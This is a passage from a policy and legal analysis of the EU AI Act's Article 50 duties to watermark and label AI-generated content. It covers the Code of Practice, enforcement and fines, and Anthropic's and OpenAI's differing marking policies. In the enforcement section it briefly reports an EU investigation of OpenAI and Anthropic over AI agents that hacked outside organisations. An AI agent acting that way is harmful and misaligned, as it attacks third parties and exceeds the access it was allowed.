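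A draft of the European Commission's Code expected makers of generative models to add marking techniques to them, but the final text only encourages signatories that make models to build in watermarking and have a detector ready before the model goes on the market. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that model makers may sign the section for providers although Article 50(2) does not directly bind them. A model maker that signs accepts those commitments for the model itself, so firms that build on the model can rely more safely on its marks.

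Some model providers already mark the output they supply through an API. Anthropic says it marks output from supported Claude models on its developer platform as well as in its own apps, though some platforms or features may not support every type of mark. An app firm would have to check whether the features it uses do. It must also consider its own role. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* tells companies that use Claude that the watermark serves Anthropic's duty as a provider but doesn't settle the separate question of their own duties.

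### Models that anyone can download

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Article 50 does not bind a company that publishes only the weights, but a company that adds a ready-to-use chat program has supplied a system and must mark the system's output.

Watermarks are easy to avoid when users run a model at home, because they control the software that selects each word. They can delete the watermarking step or download a program without it.

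In the first draft of the Code, from December 2025, the experts tried to address this by suggesting that developers of open-weight models encode "structural" marks in the weights during training, according to Cooley. The model would then tend to produce a detectable pattern whatever software ran it, and firms that built on the model would inherit the mark. The final Code contains no such measure.

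WITNESS, an organisation that works on video, technology and human rights, objected in its comments on the second draft. It argued that without the measure, nobody from the model's maker to the user would have any obligation when people use open weights privately or informally. These users, including people who deliberately spread disinformation, would face "zero friction". WITNESS accepted that the doubts about feasibility were real and proposed sharing the work. The company that releases a model would build in the mark, those who fine-tune it would preserve the mark where they could, and platforms that distribute models would ensure that the models kept or received one.

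WITNESS is right about the gap. When a private user makes a deepfake with a commercial chatbot, the provider's mark at least remains. Structural marks may not stop the people WITNESS is most worried about. Someone with a motive can train the model further until the pattern fades, or use one of the many unmarked models already in circulation, which nobody can recall.

The legal objection is harder to answer, because the Code exists to help companies comply with Article 50, which does not bind companies that publish only a model. WITNESS considered the measure within legal scope and referred the drafters to existing analysis. The drafters could have kept the measure as a recommendation, since the Code contains many of those. A mandatory measure would have required more of signatories than the Act does and given model makers another reason not to sign.

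### The rules applied to five companies

The Californian company that sells its chatbot in the EU is a provider under point (a), so it must provide the notice, the marks and a detector for its European service. It must also mark a report that an American employee writes with the chatbot for the Munich office. On the broad reading, this is because the system is on sale in Europe. On the narrow reading, it is because people in Europe will use the report. The two readings give different answers only for output that will not be used in Europe, such as the florist's printed flyer.

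An image generator accepts only customers in the United States. A man in Denver uses it to make a lifelike picture of a bear in a supermarket and posts it for his friends, and a stranger in Hamburg reposts it. The generator's maker can call this incidental use and has no duty to mark the picture. Neither the man nor the stranger has to label it, because the man acted privately and the stranger did not use the AI system. If a supermarket chain in Denver made the picture and posted it publicly as an advertisement, the chain would have to label it on the European Commission's reading, because it foresaw European viewers. The generator's maker would still have no duty to mark it.

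**An American-only service whose client sends the output to France.** An advertising agency in Chicago uses the same generator to make a lifelike picture of a family at breakfast for a French supermarket's posters. The European Commission counts lifelike pictures of invented people as deepfakes, so the agency must label the picture because it is a deployer and directs the picture to France. The supermarket is not a deployer if it only ordered the posters and left the use of AI to the agency.

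Whether the Act covers the generator's maker depends on what the maker knew. If its terms forbid use in Europe and it has never heard of the campaign, the use is unauthorised and probably unforeseeable. If its sales staff helped the agency prepare the French posters, it can claim neither, and it should mark the posters. The ordinary case falls between these two: a company sells to agencies, knows that they have foreign clients and never asks where the pictures will be used. Recital 22 does not settle this case, because the agency intended the picture for France and the maker had no intention either way. Even if the maker is bound, the recital limits the Act to output meant for the EU, so one French campaign would not oblige the maker to mark everything it makes for Americans.

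**A French app on an American model.** A start-up in Lyon sells a study app that sends pupils' questions to an American model through an API and shows them the answers. The start-up is the provider and must build in the notice, mark the longer answers and arrange for detection. The American company has no obligations under Article 50 for the app. If it watermarks all its API output, the start-up can rely on that watermark after checking that it works in the app. Otherwise, the start-up must add a watermark to the output itself or find another supplier. The start-up also has pupils in Montreal and Dakar. Its being based in Lyon does not settle whether it must mark their answers, which is the same question raised by the florist in Ohio.

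**A Spanish firm hosts a Chinese open-weight model.** A laboratory in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a language model, and a firm in Valencia runs the model on its own servers and sells a chatbot under its own name. The firm in Valencia is the provider. Unlike the start-up in Lyon, it controls the software that selects each word, so it can add a text watermark without asking anyone. The laboratory has no duty under Article 50 as long as it publishes only the weights. If it also opened its own chat website to European customers, it would become the provider of that service and would have to mark the service's output. If the firm in Valencia only rented out servers on which its customers ran the model and built their own products, those customers would have to mark the output.

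## Who enforces the rules and what penalties apply

The Californian company and the start-up in Lyon must both mark their output. The AI Office supervises the Californian company because it built both the chatbot and its underlying model, while national authorities supervise the start-up because it rents its model from another provider.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

In the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act and gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for an AI system in either of two situations:

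1. The system is based on a general-purpose AI model, and the same provider developed both, or two providers in the same corporate group did.
2. The system is itself a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or is part of one. The threshold for "very large" is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The rule on corporate groups prevents a company from changing its supervisor by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

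National authorities remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise meet the first condition. These are systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices; systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids; systems for the courts; and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The last exception applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". That paragraph concerns only financial institutions, so the legislators probably meant the limit to apply only to them. Few chatbots or image generators fall under these exceptions, and the exceptions do not apply to systems on very large platforms.

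The AI Office's responsibility covers providers. It covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group.

| Situation | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The Californian company sells a chatbot built on its own model | AI Office |
| The same company uses its image generator to make a deepfake for its own advertising | AI Office |
| The start-up in Lyon sells a study app built on an American model | National authorities |
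| The firm in Valencia sells a chatbot built on a Chinese open-weight model | National authorities |
| A very large social network builds a small firm's chatbot into its service | AI Office |
| The Hamburg newspaper publishes a deepfake made with the Californian chatbot | National authorities |

National authorities probably enforce the rules for a generator built on a narrow model, such as one that only clones voices, even if the same company made the generator and the model, because such a model is not general-purpose.

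The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. It can fine them up to €750,000 for breaching the transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

Because the AI Office's responsibility is exclusive, a German authority that finds unmarked pictures from the Californian chatbot cannot fine the company. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months, saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The Act names no lead authority for firms under national supervision, so several countries could in principle open cases about the same study app, though each must take account of fines the others have already imposed for the same breach.

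### From complaint to fine

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain, and the AI Office has opened an online tool for complaints about the providers it supervises. For example, a fact-checker in Vienna could complain if she found in January 2027 that pictures from a Californian chatbot carried no marks showing they were AI-generated. The Omnibus sets a deadline for answering a national authority's request, but not for answering a complaint like hers.

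The AI Office can begin with a simple request for information under Article 75a(3), such as a request for the company's test results. The company may decline to answer, but if it answers, it must not mislead, and it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for a false answer. The AI Office can also demand the information by formal decision, which makes an answer compulsory. Under Article 75a(6), it can order the company to preserve data, give access to the chatbot, and explain how it works.

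The AI Office can also test the chatbot without the company's help. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity. An official could therefore subscribe as an ordinary customer, generate several hundred pictures, crop and compress them, and run them through the company's detector. The AI Office may appoint outside experts for such work and inspect business premises in the EU, but most of the evidence for a marking case is in the output. Deciding how many missed marks amount to a breach is harder, since neither the Act nor the Code sets an error rate.

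If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation under Article 75a(2), though it may use its other powers before that. The company can then offer commitments, such as repairing its watermark by a fixed date. The AI Office can make these commitments binding under Article 75b and end the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information.

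If the company does not offer acceptable commitments, the AI Office sends it preliminary findings. The company can see the file, except for confidential and internal documents, and defend itself. The AI Office may then issue a non-compliance decision under Article 75c, order the company to correct the problem within a reasonable period, and impose a fine at the same time. If the company still does not comply, it faces penalties for each day of delay.

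As a last resort, the AI Office can restrict the chatbot's sale or withdraw it from the EU market under Article 16(3) of the market surveillance regulation. It must first notify the national authority for the market concerned. Withdrawal would be hard to justify against a company that is repairing a weak watermark, so this power matters mainly against one that refuses to mark its output at all.

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine or daily penalty that the AI Office imposes. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, and it can charge the company for the investigation. It has five years to act, starting when a continuing breach ends.

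A case against a Hamburg newspaper for an unlabelled deepfake would follow German procedure. The national authority has broadly similar powers under the market surveillance regulation. Member states set their own penalties within the AI Act's limits, and these may include warnings and other measures besides fines.

### The size of the fines

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for firms with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

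The Omnibus extends the lower cap on fines to small mid-cap enterprises. These are firms too large to count as small or medium-sized, but with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. The corresponding limits for small and medium-sized firms are 250 employees and either €50 million in turnover or €43 million on the balance sheet. The extension covers breaches of Article 50 and misleading answers to authorities, but not the practices that the Act prohibits.

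| Company | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion turnover | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 million turnover, 1,000 employees | €9 million | €15 million |
| €120 million turnover, 600 employees | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| €40 million turnover, 150 employees | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

The maximum fine jumps when a firm outgrows the mid-cap definition. A firm with a turnover of €150 million and 740 employees risks at most €4.5 million, but with 760 employees it would risk up to €15 million. The SME and mid-cap definitions both generally count the staff and revenue of parent companies, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large AI company doesn't qualify for the lower limit. A start-up without revenue seems to face no fine on a literal reading, because 3% of its turnover is zero, but an authority could still order it to mark its output.

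The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so sales outside the EU raise the maximum fine even if the breach concerns only pictures made for Europeans. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earns a tenth of that in the EU, the maximum fine equals 30% of its annual EU revenue. That gives it a strong reason to mark its output when it is unsure whether the Act applies.

The AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company ignores a binding order. For the same company, this is about €2.7 million a day. After 219 days, the penalties could exceed the maximum fine.

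Fines may be far lower than these maximums. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and how well the company cooperated. A provider whose watermark fails after an unusual edit is in a much better position than one that never added a watermark.

### The legal effect of signing the Code

Signing the Code gives a company evidence that it complies with Article 50. According to the July 2026 adequacy assessment, as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, companies may rely on the Code wherever they are based, but following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

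The marking and labelling Code also has a weaker legal basis than the code for general-purpose AI models. The Act expressly lets model providers rely on their code to demonstrate compliance, but Article 50 contains no such provision. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the marking and labelling Code by a formal legal act, which could have given it general validity across the EU. The Code is now backed only by the Commission's opinion that following it is adequate.

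The Commission's opinion still has practical value, particularly for companies the AI Office supervises. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it would find it awkward to fine a company for using methods the Commission had approved. A national court has less reason to defer to that opinion.

A signatory gets easier supervision and possibly lower fines, but it must accept every commitment in a section. A provider can't, for example, agree to use metadata but refuse to use watermarks. A signatory can withdraw later, but it then loses these advantages.

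The Code is voluntary, so before fining a company for breaking a promise in it, the AI Office would have to show that the company also breached Article 50. But if a company offers commitments during an investigation and the AI Office makes them binding, breaking one is enough for a fine.

The European Commission confirms that not signing the Code is no offence, but a company that doesn't sign has to justify its own measures to the authorities. For example, a provider that marks pictures only with a watermark, without digitally signed metadata, would need test results showing that the watermark meets the Act's four requirements as far as is technically feasible. For a large company, this is mostly extra legal and technical work, but a small firm could spend more on preparing the evidence than on adopting a ready-made method from the Code.

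### Providers without an office in the EU

The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk AI systems, and of general-purpose models other than some open-source ones, to appoint a representative in the EU. A company doesn't need one merely because Article 50 applies to it. The Californian company therefore needs a representative because of its model, if it has no EU office. A Canadian firm that sells an ordinary writing app built on someone else's model does not need one.

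The lawyer Andreas Mätzler lists appointing a representative among the preparations the AI Office expects of model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). His firm acts as a representative for such providers and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Act itself requires the appointment.

The AI Office can request information from the American company that supplies the Canadian firm's model as easily as from a company in Paris. National authorities would handle requests about the app itself. Either authority can test the product remotely and impose a fine, but neither can search an office in Toronto or San Francisco.

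Collecting the fine is harder. An authority can pursue a company's assets inside the EU, including bank accounts, subsidiaries and payments owed by European customers. To collect elsewhere, it would generally need a foreign court's help, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. There is a precedent in data protection law. In 2022 the French data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no EU office, €20 million. In 2023 it added €5.2 million because the company had not complied with its order. Clearview denied that EU data protection law applied to it.

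An authority has more influence over a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. A withdrawal order would bar the company and its European resellers from supplying the product there. Business customers that need working AI-content marks for their own products may leave before an order is issued.

Authorities could also enforce the rules through app stores. The market surveillance regulation requires online services to cooperate with authorities, in specific cases, to reduce risks from products offered through them. If a product poses a serious risk and there is no other effective way to address it, an authority can also demand the removal of online content about the product and, if that fails, have access to a website restricted. A tool that produces fraudulent voice recordings might meet that test, but an image generator that fails to mark harmless pictures almost certainly would not.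 Apple or Google might remove an app after a formal withdrawal order, but Article 50 does not require them to check every app for watermarks.

Enforcement therefore depends more on how much business a company does in Europe than on where it is based. A provider with thousands of European subscribers has revenue to protect there, even if all its staff are in California. The Kansas car dealer whose deepfake is merely visible in Europe has little to lose there, and an authority with limited staff has little reason to pursue the dealer. The European Commission's broad reading of the Act puts companies like the dealer at legal risk, but few of them will probably be fined.

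### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office's powers over AI models and the systems it supervises took effect on 2 August 2026. Its powers over models are separate from those it would use in an Article 50 case, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same maximum fine for model providers. Reports of "AI Act enforcement" since August have mostly concerned models.

Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported in late August that the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. The requests covered their duties as model makers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks.

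The first publicly named cases also concern the behaviour of AI agents rather than marks or labels. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent these requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

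No investigation, fine or binding commitment under Article 50 appears to have become public by 5 December. This is only weak evidence that providers are complying or that enforcement is lenient. The AI Office must publish final decisions, but the Omnibus does not require it to announce information requests or new investigations. The marking duty has also applied for only three days to systems that were on the market before August, which include most of the best-known chatbots.

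National enforcement started late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up their authorities and name a single contact point. Only eight had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. More may have done so since. By the end of 2025, Denmark had chosen its Agency for Digital Government as an authority and Italy its national cybersecurity agency. But a country can designate an authority without giving it staff who can test a watermark. When the rules took effect, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

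The delay matters more for the study app in Lyon and the newspaper in Hamburg than for the Californian company, which the AI Office can supervise without waiting for any member state. Deployers like the newspaper add almost all visible labels, so enforcement of the part of Article 50 that readers notice most depends on national authorities, which were the slowest to start.

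## Why some companies mark output for users everywhere

No court has ruled on whether providers must mark output for users outside the EU, and no authority has announced a case about marking. AI companies have therefore had to decide for themselves how widely to mark output outside the EU. Anthropic marks text from its Claude models for users worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". OpenAI has the same duty and a similar product but chose to watermark its chatbot's text only in the EU.

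### Anthropic's rollout

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 as a provider of both models and systems, so its commitments also cover the models it supplies to other firms. It promised to mark text and files from every Claude model it launched in the EU on or after 2 August. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) dates the start of marking to that day. But on 14 August Anthropic still described the text watermark as a feature of future models, so the first watermarked text may have come a little later.

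Anthropic took longer to mark the output of its older models. It lists three kinds of mark for each model: text watermarks on its own services, text watermarks on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and signed metadata in files. In early November, it listed only one of the three for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It also had not finished adding the watermark to three other models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. By 3 December, a day after the EU's deadline, Anthropic listed all three marks for 18 of its 19 models. The exception was Opus 3, an old model whose marks do not extend to the cloud partners' services.

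Anthropic has been slower to release its detector than to mark its output. According to The Next Web, the company told Business Insider in August that it would release a free detection service for anyone to use. In December the text detector was still in private preview, though Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

In December Anthropic still promised to mark output wherever it offers Claude. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* treats this worldwide scope as the company's choice, not a legal obligation. That is correct only under the narrower reading of the Act.

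### What other companies have announced

The European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the Code's provider section on 18 November, up from the 82 that The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reported in August. The table combines the Commission's list with what is known about the companies' marks.

| Company | Provider section of the Code | Images, audio and video | Text |
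|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed metadata on supported files, worldwide | Watermark, worldwide |
| OpenAI | Signed | Watermark and signed metadata on images, watermark on audio, with no regional limit stated | Watermark for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, optional for API customers worldwide |
| Google | Signed | SynthID watermark, with a detector for images and video available worldwide | SynthID watermark in Gemini since 2024 |
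| Meta | Signed | Signed metadata | Committed under the Code |
| Microsoft, Mistral | Signed | Committed under the Code | Committed under the Code |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance | Not on the list | Article 50(2) applies to systems they sell in the EU | Article 50(2) applies to systems they sell in the EU |

"Committed under the Code" means only that a company has made a promise about its systems on the EU market. It does not show whether Microsoft, for example, also marks text for a customer in Japan.

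Meta's signature is more surprising than the others. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign an earlier EU code, on general-purpose AI models, and complained that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, signed only one chapter of that code. Amazon signed the earlier code but does not appear on the Commission's list for the new one. Meta may have found the marking Code easier to accept because it includes some measures the company already takes. InfoQ (2026) lists Meta among several developers that had adopted signed metadata for AI-generated media.

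Google was watermarking text in Gemini long before the duty applied. But in August The Next Web counted Google among the companies that had not introduced text marking for the European rules, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's text carries a watermark that meets them.

For images and video, Google has gone further than the Code, which asks for detection only "in the Union". Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the company released its detector worldwide in October and planned to cover output from Apple's models soon. Since August, however, users have been able to remove the visible watermark from Google's AI content, though the invisible one stays in place, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*.

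OpenAI is the most useful comparison with Anthropic because it treats text differently from other output. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how OpenAI added signed metadata to its images from 2024, then SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Output from both ChatGPT and the API carries these marks. In its guidance for business customers, OpenAI presents this as a benefit because customers can pass the marks on without investing anything themselves. In October, OpenAI extended the work to text "in the EU, to comply with the EU AI Act".

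### Why marking by region is hard

Suppose a copywriter in Toronto asks a chatbot for a brochure and emails it to a client in Milan. The provider sees only a request from Canada and has no way of knowing about the client. It also can't add a good watermark after the text has been generated.

The provider knows even less about the people who use its model through an API. The start-up in Lyon sends every request from its own servers, whether the pupil is in Lyon, Montreal or Dakar. An American app with a few thousand users in Spain looks entirely American to the provider. Many app firms also need their provider's help to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and a provider that marks all output already gives them that help.

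People can also disguise where they are. A student in Berlin who wants unmarked text can use a virtual private network to appear to be in New York. Most people would not bother, but someone who plans to deceive others has a reason to.

Anthropic applies its text watermark "at the model level", so the same mark appears in every product and on every cloud service. The watermark is not a fixed part of the trained network, and the same model can run without it.

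When Anthropic announced its plans, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why, if the technique needs no retraining, the company wouldn't use it only for EU users. Someone replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up when it generates it, so marking everything is the only reliable way to comply. The reply is correct about the copywriter in Toronto, but it shows only that a regional switch would miss some texts, which a company may accept. Anthropic hasn't explained what it means by "durable". It may mean a switch that keeps working as customers move, build apps and pass texts on, which is a much stricter requirement than a switch that works today.

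### What a regional switch needs

A provider could mark output only for users in the EU, using information it already has. For each request, the server would check the account's country and the connection's apparent location. If either is in the EU, the server would add an instruction to the request telling the software to pick words with the secret key. Otherwise, the software would use ordinary random numbers. API customers can already adjust how random the output is for each request, so adding one more setting would be a small technical change.

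The rules around the setting take more work. A French subscriber on holiday in Texas should still get marked text, so the server should act on either signal alone. A multinational company may also want text marked for its American staff, because they write for colleagues in Munich. App firms must be able to request marking, and cloud partners must pass the request on. The provider also needs records to show the AI Office that the setting works.

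OpenAI has announced a switch of this kind, which Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, on every subscription plan, were to start receiving text with OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, over the weeks after 5 October. API customers anywhere in the world could opt in for certain models from 5 October, and OpenAI was working with cloud partners to offer the same option. Approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector.

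The API option lets the app firm decide whether to watermark output, which helps because OpenAI cannot see the app's end users. The app firm has the legal duty and usually knows better than OpenAI where its users are. The start-up in Lyon can turn the watermark on, and a firm with customers only in Brazil can leave it off.

The switch for ChatGPT is less complete. If an employee in Ohio uses ChatGPT to write a report for the Munich office, OpenAI doesn't mark the text, although the Act requires a mark on either reading. OpenAI has accepted some legal risk to avoid marking most users' output.

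How much a worldwide watermark would reduce that risk depends on how well it survives changes to the text. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector, when set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. If the client in Milan edits the brochure before printing it, the mark may well be undetectable whichever policy the provider follows.

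### When one version is cheaper than two

A company that cares only about its own costs should mark everywhere if

*M* < *S* + *P*

where *M* is the yearly cost of marking output for users outside the EU, *S* is the extra cost of running two versions, and *P* is the expected penalty for EU-bound output that escapes the regional switch. The expected penalty is the chance of a penalty in a given year multiplied by its size.

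The figures below are invented, in millions of euros a year. They are based on a €200 million penalty, with a 2% chance for the two text products and 4% for the image generator, since an unmarked lifelike picture is more likely to attract attention.

| | Business writing tool | Consumer chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and support | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Profit lost when non-EU customers leave | 4 | 40 | 0 |
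| **Marking outside the EU (*M*)** | **5** | **41** | **2** |
| Running two versions (*S*) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected penalty (*P*) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| ***S* + *P*** | **10** | **10** | **14** |
| Cheaper policy | Mark everywhere | Mark in the EU only | Mark everywhere |

The result here depends on how customers react. Computing costs hardly matter, since Anthropic says that its watermark adds no tokens, has a negligible effect on speed and leaves the price unchanged. The consumer chatbot's provider would switch to worldwide marking only if its expected penalty rose above €35 million, which would require a 17.5% yearly chance of the €200 million penalty.

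The calculation assumes that unmarked output for non-EU users is lawful unless it is bound for Europe. If the Court of Justice adopted the broader reading of Article 50(2), every answer left unmarked by the regional switch would be a breach. With a 20% chance of a penalty, *P* would then be €40 million, and the chatbot's provider would do better to mark output everywhere.

There is some evidence that customers react differently to marks on text and on images. Search Engine Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text. Many of them might not have followed through, and the survey was done before the EU duty, when users could expect rival chatbots to stay unmarked. Still, reduced use by even a small fraction of them would be expensive for a company of OpenAI's size. Objections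 have also continued. Reece (2026), a blogger who compared the two companies' policies in October, called the whole idea "largely misguided" and hoped OpenAI would not expand it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) gives a different reason for the company's caution. It describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says views about its benefits are still developing. Both reasons could be true, and both favour a small launch.

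OpenAI's decision also raises *M* for Anthropic. A customer in Texas who dislikes watermarks can move to ChatGPT, but would have few alternatives if every large developer marked text worldwide. However, some business customers want the marks, and the developer Donn Felker, whom The Next Web quotes, notes that marks help AI companies avoid training new models on old models' output. A company that values either benefit has a lower *M*, perhaps a negative one.

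The formula leaves out people who dislike the marks but stay. A subscriber in Texas who grumbles and keeps paying costs the company nothing.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices, first in a 2012 article and then in a 2020 book. The Next Web similarly described Anthropic's worldwide marking as European rules shaping products well beyond the EU. Bradford also describes a second route, in which other governments copy EU law, but Anthropic's decision concerns only the first. She sets five conditions for EU rules to spread through companies' choices.

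| Bradford's condition | Text marks | Image marks |
|---|---|---|
| The EU market is too valuable to give up | Met for large developers | Met for large developers |
| The EU can enforce its rules | Partly met | Partly met |
| The EU's rule is the strictest | Met | Doubtful |
| Companies cannot escape by moving elsewhere | Met | Met |
| One version for the world is better than two | Met for Anthropic, not for OpenAI | Mostly met |

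Because the EU has 450 million inhabitants, a company like OpenAI easily meets the first condition, but a small American app with a handful of European users does not. The fourth condition holds because the duty depends on having European customers, so a company can't escape it by moving its office from Dublin to Dallas. Enforcement is still uncertain. The AI Office can impose large fines, but there is no public record of it doing so over marking, and a company that expects little enforcement will estimate a low *P*.

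Companies may be following another government's rules instead of the EU's if those rules are at least as strict. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from large generators but not text, so it isn't the reason for Anthropic's text watermark, as Barnes & Thornburg points out. China's labelling rules cover text but only encourage hidden watermarks. The EU is therefore very probably the cause of text marking, as Anthropic says, but it is one of several causes of image marking.

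The dates also make the EU's influence on image marking hard to measure. OpenAI began attaching metadata to its images in 2024, more than two years before Article 50 applied. The company might have done so without the EU rule, or it may have anticipated the requirement, since negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on Bradford's fifth condition, non-divisibility. She distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for keeping a single version. The legal reason depends on how Article 50(2) is read, which is unsettled. The technical reason is weak, because OpenAI's design shows how a provider can separate its users. The economic reason remains, and its strength depends on a company's customers. Anthropic's text watermark is an example of the Brussels effect, but it depends on non-divisibility, the easiest condition to reverse. If Anthropic found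 a way it trusted to limit the watermark by region, one change of settings could end the effect.

### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies have sometimes responded to EU rules by holding a product back. Google released its Bard chatbot, now Gemini, in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority had asked for more information. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same authority objected to its plan to train models on users' public posts. It launched the assistant there in March 2025. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models released in September 2024, gave individuals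 and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that could process images.

These disputes were about what data a company could train on or how far it had to open its phones to competitors, not about marks, and a company could lose far more from those rules than from a watermark. A large developer would be unlikely to give up its European revenue to avoid marking text. But a small image-generation company in Denver, with 200 subscribers in Europe and no engineer to spare, might reasonably block those subscribers, and its American users would then notice no effect from the EU rules.

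### Marks on content that the law exempts

Companies that mark output worldwide do so even in places where the law may not require it. When marking is built into the model, it also covers kinds of content that the law exempts, even inside the EU. For example, the Commission's Guidelines exempt grammar correction, but Claude's watermark applies to any text the model produces.

The Guidelines exempt light grammar checks and translations, so marking them goes beyond what the rules require. This makes little practical difference for a light grammar check, because the mark is usually too faint to detect, but a translation can carry a mark as strong as an original essay's.

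Marking beyond what the rules require is easier to see in files, because signed metadata does not weaken when the model has done little. Anthropic attaches it to supported files that Claude has made or only processed, and lists file conversion among the ordinary tasks that can leave a mark. If a photographer asks Claude to convert her own picture from PNG to JPEG, the new file may carry a signed note of Claude's involvement, even though the Commission lists format changes as exempt edits. The note is accurate, but a picture editor reading it in a hurry could mistake the photograph for an AI image.

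A provider could try to switch the marks off for exempt tasks, but it would have to classify each request before answering it. Many requests combine tasks, such as a grammar check, a friendlier tone and a new closing paragraph. If the software wrongly treats such a request as proofreading, the provider sends out unmarked text that needed a mark. Marking proofread text breaks no rule, because the Act's exemption only removes the duty to mark, so the cautious choice is to mark both proofreading and new writing.

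OpenAI's regional approach does not avoid this problem. Its European rollout includes Codex, which people use mainly to write software, although the Guidelines exempt source code.

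## What compliance costs and how much is due to the EU

No AI company appears to have published what it spends on complying with Article 50, and the European Commission does not seem to have ever estimated the cost of marking AI-generated content. The large figures cited in debates about the AI Act mostly cover other duties. Splitting the cost into its parts still allows a rough estimate.

### The parts of the cost

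| Part | Grows with the number of users? | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Hardly | No published figure |
| Computing while the model writes | Yes | Less than 1% more time per token |
| Detection service | Only if more people check | The Code accepts that running one can be expensive |
| Testing and documentation | Hardly | No published figure |
| Legal work | Hardly | £2,751 per product, an assumption that covers notices only |
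| Lost customers | Yes | Almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use it less |

Engineers can start with Google's free code for SynthID-Text and the open C2PA standard. Most of the work lies in fitting the marks into every product, file type and cloud service, and then into older models. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, reports that businesses told the Commission in 2025 they worried about the cost and difficulty of adding marks to systems already on sale. The Commission proposed giving those systems until 2 February 2027, but the legislators set the deadline at 2 December 2026. Interoperability adds more work, and Puccetti found that no method for marking text can achieve it unless providers reach agreement with each other and with the authorities.

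In its 2025 paper, the European Commission values an hour of work in information services at about €40. At that rate, five full-time engineers would cost €400,000 a year. A leading American developer may pay several times as much. At €400,000 per engineer, the same team would cost €2 million a year.

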